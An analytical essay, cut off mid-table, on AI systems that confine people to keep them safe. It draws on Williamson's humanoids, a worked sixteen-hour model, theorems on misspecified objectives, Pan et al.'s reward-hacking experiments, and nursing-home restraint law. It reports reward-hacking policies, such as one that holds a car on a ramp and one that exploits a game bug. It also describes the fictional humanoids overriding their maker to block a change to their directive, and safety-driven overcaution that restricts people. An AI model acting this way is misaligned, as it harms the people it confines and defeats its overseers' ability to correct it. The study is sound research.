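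A few details do not fit so well. A strict guardian would ban alcohol and nicotine, but the humanoids only ration one and disapprove of the other. The duty to serve gives a humanoid a reason to open a door for someone, but not to remove the handle. Removing it would require another reason, such as a tiny risk of trapped fingers, and even that would be enough for a machine whose only goal is to prevent harm.

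### A day of sixteen hours

An invented model shows how this works in numbers. A woman has sixteen waking hours to divide among resting, cooking, visiting friends by car and walking in the hills. Call the hours she spends on them *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃ and *h*₄. An hour of rest carries no risk, an hour of cooking carries 1 unit, an hour of visiting carries 2 and an hour in the hills carries 4. Her total risk for the day is therefore

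*R* = *h*₂ + 2*h*₃ + 4*h*₄

and the day is worth this much to her:

*V* = √*h*₁ + √*h*₂ + 2√*h*₃ + 2√*h*₄ − 0.1*R*

Because of the square roots, each extra hour of an activity adds less than the hour before. Friends and hills count double, because she enjoys them more. She dislikes risk, so the formula subtracts a tenth of a point for each unit of risk.

On her best day, a few more minutes would be worth the same to her whichever activity she spent them on, because otherwise she could do better by moving time from one to another. That day has about 5.2 hours of rest, 2.5 of cooking, 5.7 of visiting friends and 2.6 of walking, and is worth 9.4.

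A machine that minimises *R* alone keeps her resting for all sixteen hours, and her day is then worth 4.0. The humanoids reach their result by banning one activity at a time, so the table also shows what happens if they start with the riskiest and she rearranges her time as well as she can after each ban.

| Plan | Rest | Cooking | Friends | Hills | Risk | Worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
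| Her best day | 5.2 | 2.5 | 5.7 | 2.6 | 24 | 9.4 |
| Hills banned | 6.7 | 2.9 | 6.4 | 0 | 16 | 7.8 |
| Hills and driving banned | 11.8 | 4.2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5.1 |
| Least possible risk | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Least risk, with an hour of each activity required | 13 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7.9 |

The ban on hill walking removes about a third of her risk and less than a fifth of the day's value. Many people might think that reasonable for someone else. But the machine has no reason to stop there, because some risk remains until she does nothing but rest.

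Suppose its makers notice this and require at least one hour of each activity. The machine then gives her exactly one hour of cooking, one with friends, one of walking and thirteen of rest. This day is worth 7.9, so the patch recovers roughly 70 per cent of what she had lost, because the first hour of each activity is the most valuable. However, it helps only with activities the makers remembered to list. If she also likes swimming but nobody listed it, she will never swim, however much she enjoys it and however small the risk.

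The model also counts rest as perfectly safe, but lying down for sixteen hours a day is bad for people. A machine that measured harm over a whole lifetime would therefore make her exercise. It would still choose the exercise for its effect on her health, so it would have her walk on a treadmill rather than a hill because the treadmill is safer.

### Goals that leave something out

Russell's remark about variables missing from an objective explains why her day ends up at an extreme. She cares about her safety and her enjoyment of four activities, but the machine's objective includes only her safety. Her enjoyment of the hills falls to zero because every hour there is one she could have spent more safely. Russell claimed only that this "often" happens to missing variables. A value left out of the objective is in danger when it competes with the objective for something scarce, such as her time.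 Changing the music she listens to while she rests would not make her safer, because the music affects neither her risk nor her time.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned this observation into a theorem. In their model, an AI is supposed to serve a person who gets utility from several attributes of the world. Limited resources prevent the AI from increasing all of these attributes indefinitely, and its objective includes only some of them. They give necessary and sufficient conditions under which indefinitely optimising any such incomplete objective makes the person's overall utility arbitrarily low.

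The terms "principal" and "agent" come from economics. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes the economic problem as designing incentives for an agent whose actions the principal cannot fully observe. Hidden action plays little part in Williamson's story, because the humanoids explain each restriction to anyone who asks.

The theorem's result that utility can become "arbitrarily low" is stronger than anything in the sixteen-hour model. Her worst possible day, with sixteen hours in the hills, is still worth 1.6, because she cannot spend less than zero hours on an activity. Utility can fall without limit only if some neglected attribute can get worse without limit. The harm from confinement is usually limited, particularly when the machine also keeps everyone healthy. The theorem therefore explains the direction of the humanoids' mistake better than its size.

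The damage also may not appear at once. Suppose the woman starts with four hours of each activity, which makes her day worth 9.2. A machine that moves her time from hill walking to rest improves the day slightly at first, because four hours of walking is more than she would ideally do. The day's value rises to 9.3 when about 2.6 hours of walking remain, then falls to 7.6 when none is left. Someone who checked the machine only at the beginning would conclude that it was doing her good.

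Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two changes that can improve outcomes. One is to let the objective refer to the full state of the world instead of only a few attributes. In the woman's case, such an objective might penalise any large change to her usual day, including changes to activities nobody had thought to list. This would protect her swimming, but also habits she would be glad to lose.

Their other proposal is to let the principal update the objective over time. The makers would notice that the walks had disappeared and put them back, as in the patch above, and do the same for swimming when someone complained. Sledge tries this and discovers that the machine he built prevents it. Updating works only while the AI still accepts updates and people can tell that something is missing.

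### Goals that mention everything

An obvious response is to make the list complete. In a 2026 review of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result, the philosopher Neth praised the work but objected that it covers only objectives that leave out something people care about. An objective could respond to everything people care about and still be simpler than their real values. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues investigated such objectives in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026).

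They imagine researchers who train an AI until its values pass some test of similarity to human values, and then let it optimise the world with increasing power. They call the AI's values "η-catastrophic" if unlimited optimisation is guaranteed to bring expected human value down to η or below, whatever the starting point or method of optimisation. By this definition, minimising the woman's risk is 4.0-catastrophic.

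In the version closest to the humanoids, the test guarantees that the AI values every attribute that people value and always prefers more of it. Only the rates at which it trades one attribute against another can be wrong. Cross and colleagues prove that, when the possible outcomes are bounded, an η-catastrophic goal can pass this test exactly when some point on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where no attribute can improve without another getting worse, is worth η or less to people. In their example, an AI runs a restaurant, and some goal that rewards both the number of meals and customer satisfaction still leads it to serve as many meals as possible to customers who hate them.

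In the sixteen-hour model, every way of filling the day lies on this frontier, because more of one activity means less of another. So a goal can count everything the woman cares about and still produce a terrible day. Suppose the machine awards one point for an hour of any activity and subtracts 0.1 for each unit of risk, which is the correct weight for risk. An hour of rest then scores 1, cooking 0.9, friends 0.8 and hills 0.6, so the machine chooses sixteen hours of rest. It wrongly values the sixteenth hour of rest as much as the first, and an hour with friends no more than an hour in bed.

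Cross and colleagues also examine tests that compare the AI's values with human values across possible states of the world. In one example, an AI controls two railway switches, and people rate the four possible settings 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last is a crash. An AI that agrees about the first three but rates the crash at 1 will cause the crash. Cross and colleagues prove that when the number of states is finite and people consider none of them perfect, a single misjudged state is enough for a fully catastrophic goal. If people do consider some states perfect, the AI would have to misjudge all of those as well as a terrible one. When states vary continuously, a catastrophic goal can pass any test that allows even slight disagreement. They construct such a goal by adding a very thin spike to human values at the worst possible state.

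These proofs show that bad goals exist, but Cross and colleagues admit that the proofs don't show how often training would produce one. They call the spike unnatural and expect most natural goals that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Working out the real probability would require knowing which goals training tends to produce. It is plausible to assume that training favors simple goals, but which goals count as simple depends on the language used to describe them.

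The spike is therefore weak evidence about the humanoids. The result about trade-offs is more relevant, because people also give safety too much weight, for instance when they look after a frail relative. In this model, a moderate error does little harm but a very large one does a lot. If the machine counts everything in the woman's formula correctly except that it doubles the weight of risk, she gets 9.8 hours of rest, 1.9 of cooking, 3.2 with friends and 1.1 in the hills. That day is worth 8.9, not much less than her best. If it multiplies the weight by ten, she gets about 12 minutes of cooking, 13 minutes with friends and less than 4 minutes in the hills, and the day is worth 5.7.

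### Where the argument fails

The argument depends on the AI pursuing its goal to the limit. Cross and colleagues suggest designs that do not, such as the quantilizer, which Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer chooses from the best-scoring fraction of the available actions instead of always taking the best one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* mentions several other works that propose limiting an AI's optimising power.

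Suppose a quantilizer ranks every possible division of the woman's sixteen hours by risk and picks one at random from the safest tenth. On average she would rest for 9.5 hours, cook for 3.7, visit friends for 1.9 and walk for 0.9. The average value of such a day is 8.0, twice what she gets from a machine that minimises risk. Picking at random from all days would give a slightly higher average value, 8.2, but picking from the safest tenth cuts her average risk from 28 to 11. If the machine instead picks from the safest thousandth, the average value falls to 6.4. How well a quantilizer protects the value of her day therefore depends on the fraction its makers choose, and makers who want more safety will be tempted to choose a smaller one.

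The argument also fails if the goal includes what was missing. By the time Sledge goes to the tower, he knows what he should have added, and a machine that used the woman's own formula would give her the best day in the table. Even a roughly correct formula would do well. But the formula counts only hours, not whether she decides how to spend them. A machine could escort her to the hills for exactly 2.6 hours every day and get the highest possible score. If she values deciding for herself, the goal still leaves that out, and counting hours will not capture it.

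An AI that must ask before acting avoids some of these problems, because the person it protects can refuse a plan even if nobody has written down why it is bad. Suppose she again starts with four hours of each activity, worth 9.2 with a risk of 28, and accepts a proposal only if it leaves her at least as well off. The safest day she would accept has about 8.2 hours of rest, 2.2 of cooking, 4.1 with friends and 1.5 in the hills. It is still worth 9.2 to her, but its risk is about 16, roughly 40 per cent lower. If she had started from her best day, she would have refused every change.

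Asking for a person's consent works only if refusing leaves her no worse off. The humanoids do ask Underhill for his signature, and he never gives it, but they make refusing so expensive that he loses his business anyway. His wife freely consents to the trial, but she has seen only a clean house and an excellent dinner, and she has not agreed to live in a world without doorknobs. If the humanoids have altered someone's brain, that person's answer shows only that the operation succeeded.

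The AI must also put the need for permission above its goal. Sledge built in a rule that the humanoids could not touch him, enter a place where he was or interfere with his freedom unless he asked. They followed it for years and still stay out of his room above the garage, but they broke it when he went into the tower to change the Prime Directive.

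## A traffic controller that stops cars from merging

Williamson's humanoids and the woman with sixteen hours to fill are fictional, so they cannot show that a real program would confine anyone. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained programs on flawed goals and recorded how the programs behaved. In one simulation, the program raised the average speed of traffic by stopping a car on a ramp and never letting it join the highway. The driver was simulated, but this is the clearest small experiment in which a learned system meets its target by immobilising someone.

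The programs learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts itself to earn a higher numerical score, called a reward. The result is a policy, a rule that turns observations into actions. Pan and colleagues wrote two rewards for each test. They trained the policy on one, the proxy, and then scored its behaviour on the other, a "true" reward that represented what the designer wanted.

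### Nine proxies

The four simulations covered road traffic, an epidemic, a device that gives insulin to a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They used nine proxies in total. Some included the right considerations but gave too little weight to one of them, such as the penalty for accelerating. Another measured traffic speed only near the merge. The rest replaced one measure with another that seemed to mean much the same, or left something out.

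For each proxy, the researchers trained neural networks of different sizes, and the largest had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many adjustable parameters as the smallest. Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward. With five of the nine proxies, they also earned less true reward, which Pan and colleagues call misalignment. With four of those five, the true reward dropped sharply at a certain size, because networks above that size behaved differently from those below it. Three of these drops were in traffic and one was in the epidemic, while the insulin policies got worse without a sudden drop.

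The other four proxies did not cause this kind of harm as the networks grew. In Riverraid, a player flies a plane along a river and scores points, mainly by shooting enemies. One proxy rewarded the plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks shot less but survived longer, and they collected enough points at checkpoints to do well on the real score too. However, some networks found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game kept running. The plane could not crash there, so these networks earned a high proxy reward.

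### What happens at the merge

The traffic simulation has a highway and a ramp from which cars try to join it. Most cars follow a standard model of human driving, going as fast as they can and slowing down when they get too close to the car in front. The policy controls only how hard each autonomous car accelerates or brakes, based on the position and speed of the autonomous cars and of the cars directly ahead of and behind them. The true reward favours a short mean commute time, which the proxy replaces with a high mean velocity.

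Both sound like requests for free-flowing traffic, but a merging car forces cars on the highway to slow down and make room. The small networks had the autonomous car merge anyway, which slowed traffic slightly. The large networks stopped it on the ramp. The highway cars greatly outnumbered it and no longer had to slow down, so the mean velocity rose even though the car and its passengers were stuck. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) point out in *Correlated Proxies* that a stopped car also blocks the cars behind it on the ramp, so drivers the policy does not control are stuck too.

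An invented example shows how the two measures can diverge. Nine cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp, and each has 10 kilometres to travel. If the tenth car merges, it averages 60 km/h and the other nine average 80. If the policy holds the tenth car on the ramp, the other nine average 100. Suppose the tenth car waits for an hour and then drives its 10 kilometres at 100 km/h.

| | Tenth car merges | Tenth car waits an hour |
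|---|---|---|
| Speed of the nine highway cars | 80 km/h | 100 km/h |
| Speed of the tenth car while the others drive | 60 km/h | 0 km/h |
| Mean velocity while all ten are on the road | 78 km/h | 90 km/h |
| Journey of each highway car | 7.5 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Journey of the tenth car | 10 minutes | 66 minutes |
| Mean commute time | 7.75 minutes | 12 minutes |

If *n* highway cars each gain *g* km/h when the ramp car stops, and the ramp car would otherwise travel at *s* km/h, stopping it raises the mean velocity whenever *n* × *g* is greater than *s*. Here *n* × *g* is 9 × 20 = 180, three times the ramp car's speed of 60 km/h. With 61 cars on the highway, a gain of 1 km/h each would be enough to keep the mean higher while the ramp car's passengers were held there forever.

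The proxy can stay high while a car waits because the car's speed cannot fall below zero. However long the car waits, it lowers the total by at most its own 60 km/h, but its commute time keeps growing. This is the unlimited kind of harm in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, which was impossible when the day was limited to sixteen hours.

The outcome is a perverse instantiation because the researchers wanted short commutes and reject what they got. It is also constrained activity for the people on the ramp, who cannot go even though they want to and no rule forbids it. The humanoids confine everybody to keep them safe, but the traffic policy confines a few people for the convenience of the rest. Most drivers would be pleased with it, so a survey of average satisfaction might miss the problem.

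The experiment supports one premise of Bostrom's argument, that a capable enough optimiser finds an unwanted solution that scores higher than the intended one. It also shows that this can take little capability. Davis doubted that intelligence alone would give a machine the power to impose such solutions, but this policy already controlled the car and only had to learn that stopping it scored higher. The result does not test Loosemore's claim that a truly intelligent machine would notice its mistake, because the network receives only positions and speeds and has no information about why people commute.

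### Why the sudden change matters

A designer who tested only the small networks would have seen cars merging normally and had no warning that a larger network, trained on the same proxy, would block the ramp. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating visible trends is not enough to catch every case of reward hacking. From the outside this resembles Bostrom's treacherous turn, but no policy concealed anything. Each network was trained separately, and the small ones let cars merge because their training had not found a policy that scored better.

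Factors other than network size also mattered. When the researchers let a traffic policy control its acceleration more finely, its proxy reward stayed about the same but its true reward fell. In Riverraid, a proxy had seemed harmless as networks grew, but with long enough training, the proxy and true rewards rose together at first and then the true reward fell. A test that varies only one kind of capability could therefore miss a failure that varying another would reveal.

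The evidence for sudden change is still fairly narrow. It comes from four proxies in two simulators, and the later studies of the same traffic problem did not repeat the comparison across network sizes.

### The epidemic simulation

The epidemic simulation seems like a better example of confinement, because the policy sets the rules on social distancing. The simulation models a population based on Austin, Texas, with five levels of restriction. Each day the policy receives test results and decides whether to raise, lower or keep the level. The true reward balances public health, the economy and political cost, but the proxy leaves out political cost.

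The larger network imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller one, which kept both the average use of intensive care and the average level of restriction low. Its true reward fell because it imposed restrictions when the public could see little sign of infection, and Pan and colleagues think this might provoke unrest. This is a failure by their standard, but a much weaker example of confinement than the blocked ramp. Many people would choose an early, short restriction over a late, long one.

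The formulas confirm that the proxy reward accounts for the burden of living under restrictions but omits the public's reaction to their timing. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) prints both the proxy and the true reward in full. Each subtracts 0.1 for every simulation step spent at the strictest level of restrictions, and less for milder levels. Only the true reward also penalises raising the level while fewer than 0.5 per cent of people are infected, critically ill or dead. That penalty is 2.5 if the figure is 0.25 per cent, and 10 if it is zero. Raising the level once when the figure is zero therefore carries the same penalty as 100 steps at the strictest level.

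*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a policy trained on this proxy as keeping restrictions high even when infection rates are low. That would be closer to confinement, and a separately trained policy may well behave that way. But the description is only one line long and does not match the low average that Pan and colleagues report for their policy.

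### Who decides what the true reward is

Researchers also choose the "true" reward. In the insulin simulation, Pan and colleagues make the patient's health risk the proxy and the expected cost of treatment the true reward, reasoning that a poorer patient might prefer the cheapest treatment to the safest. They price an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, and find that the larger network's treatment is safer but costs more overall. Laidlaw and colleagues use the same simulator with health as the true reward and cost as the proxy, so a policy that counts as a failure in one paper could count as a success in the other.

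Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill give each simulation two alternative true rewards. In the traffic simulation, one of them is mean velocity. That same measure led the large networks to block the ramp, so blocking it is the right behavior if mean velocity is the true reward.

Their other traffic reward is also based on speed, but it squares the gap between each car's speed and a target speed, so one stationary car counts heavily. With the invented numbers above and a target of 100 km/h, the squared gaps add up to 5,200 if the tenth car merges and 10,000 if it waits, so this part of the reward favours merging. If there are enough cars on the highway, though, their small slowdowns together outweigh one stationary car. With thirty cars instead of nine, the total for merging rises to 13,600 while the total for waiting stays at 10,000, so this part of the reward favours making the merging car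 wait.

They also asked a language model, Gemini 3, to write rewards from descriptions, and measured how closely each reward's ranking of simulated runs matched the true reward's ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement. Given a very detailed description, the model scored 1.00 when the true reward was mean velocity, which can leave a car on the ramp, and 0.17 when it was the more complicated reward.

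Whether the blocked ramp is a perverse instantiation therefore depends on whose intentions count. Someone who had never seen either reward could still watch the simulation and notice that a car had stopped moving, because whether the passengers can leave doesn't depend on anyone's intentions.

### Detecting a bad policy

A city might rarely be able to measure the true reward, so Pan and colleagues asked whether a detector could identify bad policies without it. In this task, which they called Polynomaly, a detector uses a trusted policy, a fairly small network that people have checked and found acceptable, to classify an unknown policy as acceptable or problematic. One of the researchers labelled the unknown policies by their true reward and left out the ambiguous ones.

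Their detectors run the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compare its probability distribution over actions with the trusted policy's in the same situation. They measure the difference with one of two standard distances, the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance. The anomaly score is the mean or range of these measurements over the whole run.

The table gives the percentage chance that a detector assigns a higher anomaly score to a randomly chosen problematic policy than to a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing would give 50%.

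| Task | Policies | Problematic | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weights | 10 | 7 | 81.0 | 81.0 | 76.2 |
| Merge, speed measured only near the merge | 16 | 9 | 74.6 | 74.6 | 57.1 |
| Merge, velocity instead of commute time | 23 | 7 | 52.7 | 55.4 | 71.4 |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 | 9 | 88.9 | 88.9 | 74.1 |
| Epidemic, political cost left out | 13 | 6 | 45.2 | 59.5 | 88.1 |

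On the task where large networks block the ramp, two of the three detectors do little better than guessing. Each detector falls below 60 per cent on at least one task, and nobody could know in advance which one to trust.

Pan and colleagues do not report plain error rates, but some can be worked out from their other measure, the F-1 score, which combines the share of problematic policies a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. On the velocity task, the mean Jensen–Shannon detector's best score is 0.583, which corresponds to catching all seven problematic policies and raising a false alarm on ten of the sixteen acceptable ones. On the epidemic task, the range detector's score of 0.923 corresponds to catching all six problematic policies and raising a false alarm on one of the seven acceptable ones.

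Some of the high scores mean very little. All three detectors score 0.824 on the first task in the table, but a detector that flagged every policy would score the same, because seven of the ten policies are problematic. These are also the best scores each detector could get with its alarm threshold chosen after the labels were known, so a detector in real use would probably do worse.

The detectors also measure only how unfamiliar a policy's actions are. An excellent policy could differ from the trusted one as much as a terrible one does. AlphaGo's 37th move, for example, was good but unlike what a human would have played. None of the detectors checks whether every car can still move. Someone who had already thought of this failure could easily add that check for this road.

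### Later work on the same simulations

Laidlaw and colleagues use the distance from trusted behaviour during training instead of afterwards. They start with a base policy, which in traffic imitates human drivers. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that arise under the base policy. They say reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy.

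This definition explains why mean velocity looks like a reasonable target. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so this correlation can't be used to predict what happens if one does. In the policies they trained, Pan and colleagues found that higher mean velocity went with longer commutes. This was the only case in their tests where the proxy and the true objective were negatively correlated. Both findings can hold because a correlation depends on the behaviour over which it is measured. Goodhart's law describes the same breakdown.

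Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much a policy improves on the base policy:

gain in true reward ≥ (1/*r*) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)]

Here *r* is the correlation, both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy, and χ² measures how differently the two policies distribute their time over situations and actions. Suppose *r* is 0.6 and the proxy gain is 1. If χ² is 1, the true gain is at least 0.33, but if χ² is 4, the lower bound is −1, so the policy may have made things worse. The theorem covers only policies that do things the base policy might also do.

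They therefore train policies on the proxy reward, with a penalty for moving away from the base policy. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, where numbers closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 |
| Trained on the proxy with the best penalty | −1.15 | −10.24 |
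| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 |

In the traffic task, training on the proxy alone gave a result about 25 times worse than imitating human drivers. With the penalty, the policy achieved 84 per cent of the improvement that training on the true reward produced. In the epidemic task, it achieved only 21 per cent. Keeping a policy close to familiar behaviour stops it from blocking the ramp, but can also prevent it from finding much better ways to manage an epidemic.

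These figures make the penalty look somewhat better than it is. Laidlaw and colleagues adjusted the training so that reward hacking would appear without the penalty, so the experiment cannot show how often it would appear by chance. They also report the penalty strength that worked best on the true reward, but Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) object in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that a designer who does not know the true reward cannot choose it that way. They also found that Laidlaw and colleagues' method estimated the distance between the trained policy and the base policy poorly, so it still sometimes led the trained policy into situations the base policy never reached.

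Liu and colleagues instead train a policy against the worst reward that still has a given correlation with the proxy. In traffic, this means preparing for mean velocity to differ from the true reward in the most harmful way the correlation allows. Their policies did better than the earlier method in the worst case and stayed competitive on the true reward. The designer must still guess the correlation, and a low guess makes the policy more cautious.

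Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill change the proxy itself. In their method, a judge compares pairs of runs, one from a policy trained on the proxy and one from a reference policy, such as an imitation of human driving. The method then learns a correction that mainly lowers the reward for behavior the judge disliked, and trains a new policy on the corrected reward. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proposal to update the objective over time. The new policies beat the reference policy in every simulation, although in traffic the method's advantage over rival methods was not statistically significant.

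The researchers simulated the judge's preferences from the true reward instead of asking people, so the judge ranked runs with a blocked ramp lower because the true reward scored them lower. Real road users might disagree. A driver on the highway who compared the two runs by their own journey would prefer the one in which the ramp stayed closed.

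## Older people confined for their own safety

Care for older and disabled people is closer to Williamson's story than to the blocked ramp, because the carers restrict the same people they want to protect. It is probably the best-documented human practice in which concern for safety has reduced what people may do. The comparison with AI is only an analogy, since people make most of these decisions, and nurses get tired and worry about blame, which a machine need not do. Nurses also have the background understanding that Bostrom's AI lacks or ignores. A nurse who straps an old man into his chair knows that he enjoys walking to the window and understands what "safe" means.

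### Restraint and falls

Physical restraints in nursing homes include belts that hold a person in a chair and rails that keep them in bed. Nurses justify them mainly as a way to prevent falls, according to *Evaluation of an evidence-based guidance on the reduction of physical restraints*, a paper on a trial in nursing homes. They also use restraints to control disruptive behaviour and to stop people interfering with medical devices.

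The same researchers had surveyed 30 German nursing homes with about 2,400 residents, and found that staff restrained 26 per cent of the residents. The rate ranged from 4 per cent in one home to 59 per cent in another. Staff habits probably explain much of this difference. Some homes take frailer residents than others, but that alone is unlikely to make the rate fifteen times higher.

It is doubtful whether restraints make people safer. Observational studies link them with serious injuries, higher mortality, poorer mobility and lower wellbeing. These studies cannot show that the restraints caused the harm, because nurses are most likely to restrain frail people, who die sooner whether or not they are restrained. But a causal link is plausible, because someone strapped in a chair for months loses strength in her legs and is more likely to fall when the belt comes off.

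If belts do not reduce injuries overall, restraint may not be an example of constrained activity, since the term covers only outcomes that meet the stated value. A woman in a belt would have lost her activities without becoming safer. The belt does meet the narrower goal of keeping her from falling that afternoon. A nurse on an eight-hour shift can see that the belt prevents a fall, but the weakness caused by restraint develops too slowly for her to notice.

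Efforts to reduce restraint have mostly consisted of training staff. *Physical Restraint Use in Nursing Homes*, a review of empirical studies, judged the results inconclusive because of the studies' design and samples. The review also cites research suggesting that homes can do without restraint if they adapt the building to people with poor mobility or memory and plan each person's care around their needs. The German home that restrained only 4 per cent of its residents came close to doing so.

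### Dignity of risk

Disability advocates and care workers use the phrase "dignity of risk" for the idea that taking ordinary risks is part of adult life, so protecting someone from all of them is disrespectful. If a man who has fallen twice wants to walk to the shop by himself, a carer who accepts this idea might warn him of the danger and offer him a stick, but would let him go.

The idea does not depend on whether he would enjoy the walk. Even if the carer keeps him indoors and gives him a better afternoon than he would have had at the shop, she has still made a decision that was his to make.

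The idea is harder to apply to people who do not understand a danger or who want to harm themselves. *The Rights and Wrongs of Robot Care* gives the example of an older person who opens a drawer full of sharp kitchen knives. A carer should not suddenly restrain them, but might be right to do so if doctors had diagnosed severe suicidal tendencies. To tell these cases apart, the carer has to know something about the person.

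The same work observes that one robust way to keep anyone physically safe is to put them in a straitjacket in a padded room. This is an edge instantiation of physical safety, and it would violate the person's rights to liberty and to protection from psychological cruelty. Human carers rarely go so far, even when safety is their main instruction, because they have other values that nobody had to write down. The evidence on restraint suggests that these values limit what carers do but don't reliably prevent confinement.

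### Robots and sensors

In *Granny and the robots*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2012) consider what might happen if machines did more of this work. A robot that can recognise a cooker left on could first warn its owner. It could then turn the cooker off itself, and later it might gently hold someone back from climbing on a chair to reach a cupboard. They worry that this is a slippery slope towards "authoritarian robotics". They also describe how a house with sensors could lock the door when an older person tries to leave their room, and think this could amount to imprisonment at home without trial.

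They acknowledge the objection that if a robot could stop someone from walking into heavy traffic, surely it should. They reply that people would have to trust the robot to classify activities as dangerous or safe, and they imagine one that takes high-calorie food away from a woman to prevent her from becoming obese. More accurate classification would not solve that case. The food may well be bad for her, but most people think the decision to eat it is hers, and a better sensor would only help the robot take that decision from her more consistently.

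Many of the machines that Sharkey and Sharkey describe monitor people without confining them. At a retirement home in Osaka, robot teddy bears recorded how quickly residents answered spoken questions, and the building's monitoring network alerted staff when anyone got out of bed. A resident's freedom then depends on how staff respond to the alert, since a nurse may help her to the toilet or put her back to bed.

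*Physical Restraint Use in Nursing Homes* mentions a study that found no significant association between surveillance technology and restraint. Sensors might still make belts unnecessary, because staff could let people move about and come when they needed help. A single result cannot rule out a benefit, but it is a reason not to assume that homes with more sensors will use fewer belts.

Machines can also let people do more. Sharkey and Sharkey quote a woman whose husband had spent an hour and a half in a hospital bed asking for a bottle to urinate in. The nurse told her not to worry, because the staff would have changed the sheets. A robot wheelchair that he could summon might have taken him to the toilet. If the nurse had controlled the wheelchair, it could have kept him where he was, so its effect on his freedom depends largely on who controls it.

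Their most encouraging example is a smart home rather than a robot. Orpwood and colleagues designed it for one man with dementia, after keeping detailed records of his behaviour and consulting his daughter and care workers. The cooker and taps turned themselves off if he left them running, but he could override this. When he got out of bed at night, the toilet light came on and a voice suggested that he go there. If he approached the front door, he heard a recording of his daughter encouraging him to go back to bed. If he went out anyway, the system alerted the care staff. His continence and sleep both improved.

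This case involves only one man, and few homes could prepare so carefully for every resident. Still, the design shows that a system can make someone safer without taking the final decision away from him. The override let him keep using the kitchen even if the designers had misjudged the danger. It is less clear whether he was free to go out at night, because that depended on what the staff did when they received the door alert.

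### The Cheshire West test

Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows people to be deprived of their liberty only for certain reasons and by a lawful procedure. Under English law, the authorities may confine someone who cannot decide where to live, but only with authorisation, which the person must be able to challenge in court. In *P v Cheshire West and Chester Council and another* (2014), the UK Supreme Court had to decide when care arrangements amount to confinement and so need these safeguards. None of the three people concerned was old, but the decision also applied to older people in care homes.

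MIG was 18 at the time of the original hearing. She had a learning disability and poor sight and hearing, and lived with a foster mother whom she adored and called "mummy". She attended a further education unit every day in term time and went on holidays. She had never tried to leave the house alone, but her foster mother would have stopped her if she had.

Her sister MEG, who was 17, lived in a small residential home for adolescents with learning disabilities. She had a fuller social life than MIG and showed no wish to go out by herself. Staff sometimes restrained her physically when she became aggressive, and she took tranquillisers.

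P was 38 and had cerebral palsy and Down's syndrome. He shared a spacious bungalow close to his family home with two other residents. He visited a day centre, a hydrotherapy pool, a club, the pub and the shops, and saw his mother regularly. The council paid for 98 hours of individual support a week so that he could leave the house whenever he chose. But he could do almost nothing without staff, who sometimes had to restrain him and take pieces of his continence pads out of his mouth.

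All seven judges decided that P's arrangements deprived him of his liberty, and four decided the same about the sisters. Lady Hale, who gave the main judgment, set out what lawyers came to call the acid test. People who cannot make the decision for themselves are deprived of their liberty if they are under continuous supervision and control and are not free to leave. Leaving means moving out to live where and with whom they choose, so P's trips to the pub did not make him free to leave.

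Lady Hale held that three other facts were irrelevant: whether the person objects, how normal the home is, and why the carers impose the restrictions. "A gilded cage is still a cage," she wrote. Her main reason was that liberty must mean the same for disabled people as for everyone else. If constant monitoring and a ban on moving out would deprive Lady Hale of her liberty, they must also deprive P of his or hers. She also pointed out that someone kept in a cupboard under the stairs may not realise there is any other way to live.

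The test does not settle whether the confinement is wrong. Lady Hale kept that question separate, and a judge had already found that P's arrangements were in his best interests. The ruling led to an independent check on those arrangements, not to his release. This makes the test a useful comparison for AI, because an inspector could apply it without knowing what a system's designers intended or whether the residents liked it.

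Lord Carnwath and Lord Hodge, joined by Lord Clarke, dissented in the case of the sisters, MIG and MEG. They thought nobody using ordinary language would say that people living happily in a domestic setting had lost their liberty. They also argued that the European Court of Human Rights had always weighed many factors, and that the sisters' care was no more intrusive than their protection required.

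The dissenting judges' most awkward example was HL, an autistic man whose stay in hospital had led to the European ruling on which Lady Hale based her test. He had lived with foster carers before his admission and later returned to them. The judges noted that he was, for practical purposes, under the same degree of control with them as in hospital, yet nobody had suggested that his foster home deprived him of liberty. Lady Hale answered only that the earlier court had not had to consider this.

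The dissenters were probably right about ordinary language, but the label mattered because it led to an outside review of the arrangements. Somebody who never complains may need that review more than somebody who does.

### The cost of checking everyone

The new test greatly increased applications for authorisation in hospitals and care homes in England. The first two figures in the table come from Lady Hale's judgment, the next two from Solicitors Journal's *AGNI and the end of the acid test*, and the last from the same journal's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West in landmark deprivation of liberty ruling*.

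| Year | Applications |
|---|---|
| 2009–10 | 7,157 |
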